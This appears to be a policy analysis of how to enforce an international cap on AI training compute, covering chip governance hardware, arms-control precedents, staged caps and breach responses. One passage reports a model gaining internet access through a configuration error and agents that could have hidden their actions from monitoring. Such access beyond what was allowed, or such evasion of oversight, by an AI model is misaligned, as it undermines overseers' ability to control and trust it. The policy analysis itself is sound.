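Requiring new chips to carry governance hardware is practical because so few companies can make the chips. Ansari warns that this advantage may not last until the hardware is ready. He expects governments' leverage over chipmaking to erode by about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one. He also estimates that the work will take six to eight years or more from April 2026, so it would finish between 2032 and 2034 at the earliest. The hardware would then arrive as governments lost their leverage or afterward in the pessimistic case, and a few years before in the optimistic one.

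The two dates are scenarios with no supporting calculation. Ansari notes that experts disagree about China's progress. One study he cites describes Chinese manufacturing as generations behind in important areas, while another reports that Chinese chips are close to matching recent Western designs.

Recent evidence points to a slower catch-up, at least until 2028. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent by 2028 if it could not get foreign memory. The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia will have about 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and get about nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte, for a combined gap of about 99 to 1. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, its output would be only about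 11 percent of Nvidia's.

Epoch AI's forecast is less reassuring about the years after 2030, when Huawei plans its first chip that stacks logic circuits vertically to make up for its older factories. Export controls could also speed up the growth of the rival chip industry they are meant to hold back. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict controls have this effect.

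Two of the trends that worry Ansari weaken a hardware requirement regardless of who makes the chips or where. Distributed training makes large runs harder to detect, and better methods reduce the compute they need. Both trends continue while engineers develop the hardware, so a government could keep its leverage over chipmakers and still find that a requirement achieves less than it would have a few years earlier.

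The growth rate also affects how much a late requirement would achieve. If equipped chips started shipping at the end of 2030 and the stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, 60 percent of the stock would be equipped a year later. If sales instead stayed at the 2026 level, only about 15 percent would be equipped by then, with hardly any time left to raise that share before the pessimistic deadline.

Huawei's chips show the limits of the argument about concentration. If Nvidia's sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year and Huawei produced only 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028, Huawei would still make more than a million H100-equivalents that year. In 100 days, those chips could do four times as much computation as the loosest proposed cap allows. China could order Huawei to equip its chips with governance hardware as part of an agreement, but other governments would have to inspect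 the factories to know that Huawei had complied.

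## Deciding whether to set a cap now or wait

Chips with meters that a treaty could rely on will probably not be widespread until the 2030s. A government that waits for them will have no cap for more than five years, while one that acts sooner must rely on records, inspectors and perhaps location checks. The choice depends on how a partly enforced cap would affect those who obey it, and on whether waiting would lead to a better cap.

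### The case for waiting

Most prominent opponents of a cap do not want one later either. Amodei has called a pause infeasible and undesirable. President Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

A more careful case for waiting starts from the time needed to develop verification. Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules on data-center computation only after about five years of serious effort, though they do not argue for delay. They compare an agreement without verification to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating, so neither gets a deal that both would prefer. They also say new ways of checking missiles helped make possible the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of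 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. But the change was partly political, since Soviet leaders agreed in the late 1980s to let foreign inspectors onto their territory after refusing for decades.

The first argument for waiting is that a cap nobody can check restrains only developers who choose to comply. This objection is strong against a low cap but weak against a high one. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a developer with 10,000 hidden H100s could in 100 days train a model with 35 times as much compute as any compliant rival could use. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the same developer would need about 290 days to reach the limit.

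The second argument is that a cap would encourage owners to hide and stockpile chips. Most owners of AI chips have little reason to hide them today, which helps explain how Epoch AI could trace most of them. Under a cap, some owners would publish less about their chips, and a state that meant to cheat would try to buy chips before inspectors started counting. But waiting creates a similar incentive, because buyers could stock up before any deadline for metered chips. Scher and colleagues doubt that large secret government AI sites exist today, but think this may change as governments recognise what superintelligence would mean for the balance of power. Governments would have that reason to hide chips even without a cap.

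The third argument is that a failed cap would damage the trust needed for a better agreement later. If China or the United States caught the other cheating in 2028, it might refuse to negotiate over metered chips in 2033. Arms control offers some evidence on this.

### The case for acting now

Scher and colleagues, who make the fullest case for acting early, argue that nobody can reliably predict when a larger training run will produce dangerous abilities, so governments should set a cautious limit before that happens. Waiting would also let more hardware spread and give states time to build secret sites. These are good reasons to want a cap that works, but they do not make a cap enforceable.

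Supporters also point to the growing stock of chips without governance hardware. A cap on training does not stop this growth, because companies can keep buying chips to run the models they already have. A register of new chips would do more to address the problem and does not require a cap.

A cap might also create demand for governance hardware. Scher and colleagues expect on-chip mechanisms to allow wider use of chips with fewer inspections, which would give owners a reason to buy chips that have them. The saving on inspectors alone is too small to matter much, because permanent inspectors cost only about $75 a year per H100-equivalent on the earlier staffing estimate, while an H100 costs about $30,000.

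Owners would care much more about losing the use of their chips than about the cost of inspectors. Suppose a chip lasts five years and the inspectors' rules, such as limits on network traffic, waste 10 percent of its capacity. The owner loses about $600 a year, eight times the cost of the inspectors. A cap would therefore create real demand for meters only if enforcers restricted chips whose work they could not check. If they relied on paperwork, chip companies would have almost no reason to build meters.

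The last argument for setting a cap now is that inspectors can do much of what governance hardware would do. They can do this only at sites they know about, so the argument is much stronger for a high cap, which a small hidden site could not exceed.

### Precedents from arms control

The Biological Weapons Convention offers the best historical argument for waiting. It opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided no inspectors. A government that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union had helped sponsor the treaty, yet in the 1970s it expanded its biological weapons programme until tens of thousands of people worked in it.

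Soviet violations of the Biological Weapons Convention took years to confirm. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Western governments learned the scale of the weapons programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992, 17 years after the treaty took effect. A forbidden training run could be over in 100 days, so violations of a compute cap would have to be detected much faster to be stopped.

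It is less clear that the Soviet breach used up trust. Governments began negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s, after Yeltsin's admission, and the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose American secrets. It could have made the same argument if the Soviets had never broken the convention. As Scher and colleagues note, the convention still relies on review conferences every five years and voluntary confidence-building measures.

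The same data center can run a lawful model or train a forbidden one, just as a fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon. But nobody can copy a chip, whereas a laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from one vial. AI chips most resemble biological equipment under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, because the few hundred chips needed to break it are about as easy to hide as a laboratory.

The naval treaty that five powers signed in Washington in 1922 also had no inspectors, but it worked much better. It allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The signatories told each other the size of new ships, and naval attachés could see much of what happened in the shipyards. The three largest navies scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships. The limits on battleships largely held until Japan gave notice at the end of 1934 that it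 would leave, and they lapsed two years later.

Navies soon competed in ships that the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty limited less strictly. It set a maximum of 10,000 tons for a cruiser but no limit on the number of cruisers, so the signatories built many close to that size. Some exceeded it, including the Italian cruiser Gorizia, which British officials found to be too heavy when it put into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936. A cap on pre-training could similarly move effort into post-training and inference.

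A developer that already owns a large data center could break a cap within days, whereas a battleship took years to build, so rivals usually had time to respond. Scher and colleagues considered having governments destroy existing chips and the factories that make them, so that a country wanting to break the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips, partly to make the agreement politically possible, and accepted that a country could then break it much faster.

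The closest precedent for a temporary cap is the interim agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). It froze launchers for long-range land-based missiles for five years, at about 1,050 for the United States and 1,600 for the Soviet Union, and also limited launchers on submarines. Each side counted the other's launchers with satellites, and both promised not to interfere with those satellites or deliberately hide launchers from them.

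The 1972 SALT I agreement limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, but did not limit warheads. A single American land-based missile could carry three and a submarine missile about ten, so each side added thousands of warheads over the following decade. The launcher limits still held, and a joint commission settled several disputes about construction that satellites had seen. A second treaty, signed in 1979, limited missiles with several warheads. The United States never ratified it, but both sides largely kept to it for several years. In this case, a narrow agreement that both sides could check left enough trust to negotiate the next one.

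A large data center is somewhat like a missile launcher in that satellites can find it but cannot see what its chips are doing, just as they cannot see the warheads inside a missile. An interim cap could copy the promise in missile treaties not to conceal launchers. States might agree not to bury data centers or disguise their cooling equipment. An undeclared site with disguised cooling would then be a breach even if nobody could prove what its chips were doing.

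SALT I could also tolerate small errors, because ten hidden missiles would hardly have mattered when each side had more than a thousand. But one hidden training run may be enough to defeat a compute cap. A cap of 10^27 FLOP is closer to SALT I's launcher limits, because breaking it would take a very large number of chips.

The naval treaty and SALT I limited large objects that rivals could observe, while the Biological Weapons Convention banned activities that rivals mostly could not see. This contrast favours an early cap on very large runs rather than one starting at 10^24.

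### Limits without hardware in 2026

Several companies and governments accepted or discussed limits on AI in 2026, none of which relied on chips with governance hardware. These cases show that a company can stop training quickly but that outsiders can confirm little.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, after one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI didn't announce this until 23 October. In those 22 days, a site with 50,000 H100s could have done 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times a cap of 10^25. OpenAI's employees knew whether training had stopped, but no outsider had a mandate to check. Power use would have been poor evidence that training had stopped, because the company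 was still serving customers.

The outside evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research said in October that AI agents could have used a flaw in OpenAI's internal system to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. Such flaws matter for a cap because inspectors who add up a company's compute from its own logs would need to know that neither its staff nor its AI agents could leave work out of them.

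Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it announced on 31 August. It chose when to stop and resume, and it too had no outside body to confirm the pause. Both companies had their own safety reasons to stop, so these pauses are weak evidence of whether a company would stop when it wanted to continue.

The White House accord of September gives outsiders a larger role, but it is voluntary and sets no limit on compute. It provides for outside audits, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes a committee of independent board members at each company that is to review the audit reports and enforce any fixes. The signatories are Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the five largest owners of AI compute, did not sign.

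Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to hire its auditor by 31 December, and its board committee will aim to review compliance by 31 January 2027. The company pays the auditor, and the reports go to its own board, though the government could still publish what it learns. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says a new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation in early October, or by about the start of February.

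OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but finds that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. The assessors may therefore not see the job records needed to enforce a cap.

Employees of AI companies have also asked, in a signed letter, for tools to pace development. The letter imposes no limits, so there is no compliance to verify. It does suggest that some of the people best placed to notice a forbidden training run would want to report it, though the signers may not be typical of the staff who would work on one.

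The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. He did not mention any limit on training.

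Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government can check whether the other's armed forces comply. The incident channel is also hard to check, because a government that hides an incident will not use it.

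The talks also face a dispute over the controls a cap would need. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries opposed the American rule of 16 November on remote access to advanced chips. American officials see such rules as a way to keep chips and computing from China, so China has reason to suspect a chip register would serve the same purpose. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

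### Designing a staged cap

Scher and colleagues outline a staged path to their agreement, as a scenario rather than a recommendation. The United States and China would begin with joint declarations and shared information about AI risks. They would then set up secure communication channels, tell each other every year about their most consequential AI systems and the locations of their data centers, and give notice of very large training runs. They would negotiate a ban and test ways of verifying it only after these steps. The 2026 incident channel fits the early part of this sequence. The two countries still do not exchange data-center locations or give notice of training runs, and both measures would be useful before any cap.

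A government that wants a cap sooner could start with a high one and lower it as it learns more about where the chips are. It should judge that knowledge by the largest hidden stock one actor could plausibly hold, since a million missing chips spread among thousands of small owners are less dangerous than 100,000 in one secret project. The table is based on the assumption that a violator can train for 200 days at 40 percent utilisation.

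| Cap | Hidden H100s that could break it | What enforcers need before setting it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 145,000 | Access to the largest declared sites, notice of large runs and a register of all new chips |
| 10^26 FLOP | 14,500 | A count of chips at every declared data center and a search for undeclared sites above 10 megawatts |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,450 | Most small clusters located, and cloud providers' records combined |
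| 10^24 FLOP | 145 | Nearly every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents located |

Newer chips make a cap harder to enforce. About 830 Rubin chips working in 8-bit arithmetic could exceed a cap of 10^26 FLOP in 200 days, and they would draw only about 2 megawatts, too little for a satellite search to find. The register of new chips should therefore start while few Rubins have been sold, well before the cap falls to 10^26.

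Negotiators would have to decide how fast the cap falls. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold a year, the cap must fall tenfold about every two years to hold the abilities of permitted models constant. Lowering it from 10^27 to 10^24 at that rate would take a little over six years. If enforcers cannot improve their coverage that quickly, negotiators must either lower the cap before it can be enforced or let permitted models become more capable.

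Linking the cap to coverage also gives opponents a reason to obstruct the count, because poor coverage would keep the cap high. Governments could remove that incentive by penalizing missed targets. For example, chip companies might have to stop selling to any country or company that had not registered its existing chips by an agreed date. A government could impose this rule on its own suppliers without the other side's consent, but the rule would have little effect on China's purchases from Huawei.

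Each government would also have to decide whether to move first or only with its rival. It can start with developers and cloud providers under its own law, where inspectors and courts already have power. But a cap on American companies alone would give up part of their lead and leave China with less reason to make concessions in return. A compromise is to pass a law whose first stage takes effect at once and whose later stages depend on matching steps abroad. Chinese companies could then gain if their government delayed, so the law would need a date by which legislators either accept a unilateral cap or drop the later stages.

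A staged cap also needs a fixed review date. Scher and colleagues propose a review conference every three years but say the interval may need to be shorter. An annual review, as in Miotti's draft, would limit the gain from better methods between reviews to about threefold.

It also matters what happens to a cap when its members can't agree on changes. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, amendments need the consensus of the Executive Council, which makes the agreement hard to weaken but also lets one member block a major tightening. Negotiators could instead write the reductions into the first agreement, so that the cap falls on schedule unless every council member votes to stop it. An interim cap could also expire before its successor is ready. The SALT I Interim Agreement did so after five years, and both governments had to announce that they would keep observing it. Negotiators should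 therefore include a provision that keeps an interim cap's limits in force while talks continue.

### Agreeing on responses to a breach

A government that finds evidence of a possible breach will be under pressure to wait for more, especially if the suspect is a large company or a powerful state. Agreeing on responses in advance makes that delay harder to justify and the expected penalty clearer to anyone considering a breach.

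Scher and colleagues would give an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain. They borrowed the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, and they suggest even five may be too long. In five days, a site with 50,000 H100s can perform 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than 1 percent of a cap of 10^27 but more than eight times a cap of 10^24. Under a low cap, a large site would therefore have to stop work while investigators waited for an answer.

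An interim cap could attach a response to each kind of evidence, as in this example.

| Evidence | Response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's figures differ from its cloud or electricity records by enough compute to break the cap | Inspectors read the job logs and question staff | 5 days |
| The owner cannot account for a tenth of the chips needed to break the cap | No new chips for the owner, and a search of its other sites | 10 days |
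| A site refuses inspectors | The government cuts power to its AI chips | 1 day |
| Inspectors confirm an unfinished run above the cap | The run stops, inspectors seal the saved weights and prosecutors open a case | Immediately |
| Inspectors confirm a finished model above the cap | Controls on the weights, heavy fines or prison, and sanctions if a state was responsible | Immediately, with penalties to follow |

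These deadlines suit a domestic cap, because a government can cut power and arrest people on its own territory. With another state, a refusal to answer may be the only evidence available. In 1938, for example, Japan would not say whether it was building battleships above the 35,000-ton limit in a treaty it had declined to join. Britain, France and the United States treated this as reason enough to invoke the treaty's "escalator clause" and raise their own limit to 45,000 tons. Japan was in fact building much larger ships behind screens.

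An escalator clause would let members of a compute agreement match a rival's breach without abandoning the whole agreement. This would reduce the advantage of cheating, and no government would have to attack anyone. But members would respond to one dangerous training run by starting another, which is a serious drawback for people who fear superintelligence. The clause makes more sense for those mainly worried about falling behind a rival.

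Scher and colleagues would go much further against a project that threatened to produce superintelligence. The council could demand more monitoring, order a state to give up hardware or call for sanctions. If these measures failed, or in an emergency, any member could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centers. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and other members would agree not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression.

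The drafters note that states have already used such measures against weapons programmes, including Iran's. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy Iranian centrifuges, and both bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But in all these examples the target was much weaker than the attacker. An American strike on a Chinese data center, or the reverse, could start a war between nuclear powers, so neither government can be sure that the other would carry out the threat. Explicit permission to attack would also give governments a pretext to bomb a rival's data centers for other reasons. The drafters answer that stating the threat explicitly strengthens deterrence and lets the agreement limit it, and that the council would review each attack afterwards.

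A state can also escape a cap by withdrawing from the agreement, as North Korea did with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It then tested a weapon in 2006 and kept its programme despite sanctions. The draft requires a year's notice of withdrawal and makes the departing state surrender or disable its AI chips during that year, but a state determined to build a forbidden model is unlikely to comply. Even without governance hardware, governments could discourage withdrawal by placing important data centers in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew. However, neither China nor the United States would readily put its best chips beyond its control.

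### Signs that an interim cap has become symbolic

A cap can go on appearing in speeches and company reports after it has stopped restraining anyone. An absence of reported breaches is weak evidence that it works, since the Biological Weapons Convention had no officially admitted Soviet breach for 17 years. Enforcers should look for more specific signs:

- No developer has cancelled, shrunk or delayed a training run because of the cap, although companies have the chips and money to exceed it.
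- Enforcers do not publish the share of chips they can account for, or the share stops rising while sales continue to grow.
- Investigators take longer to resolve a case of missing chips than a cheat would take to train a model. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, 29,000 missing H100s would need an answer well within 100 days.
- The only people who confirm a developer's compute figures are its employees and auditors it has chosen and can dismiss.
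- Governments exempt military or intelligence sites with enough chips to break the cap, and no other party can inspect them.
- Developers report flat pre-training compute while their spending on post-training rises steeply, as navies built cruisers when they could not build battleships.
- A review date passes without a lower cap, although better training methods have made the permitted models more capable.
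- An agreed response falls due and the government grants an extension. One extension may be reasonable, but a second for the same company or state would tell every other developer that the penalty is negotiable.
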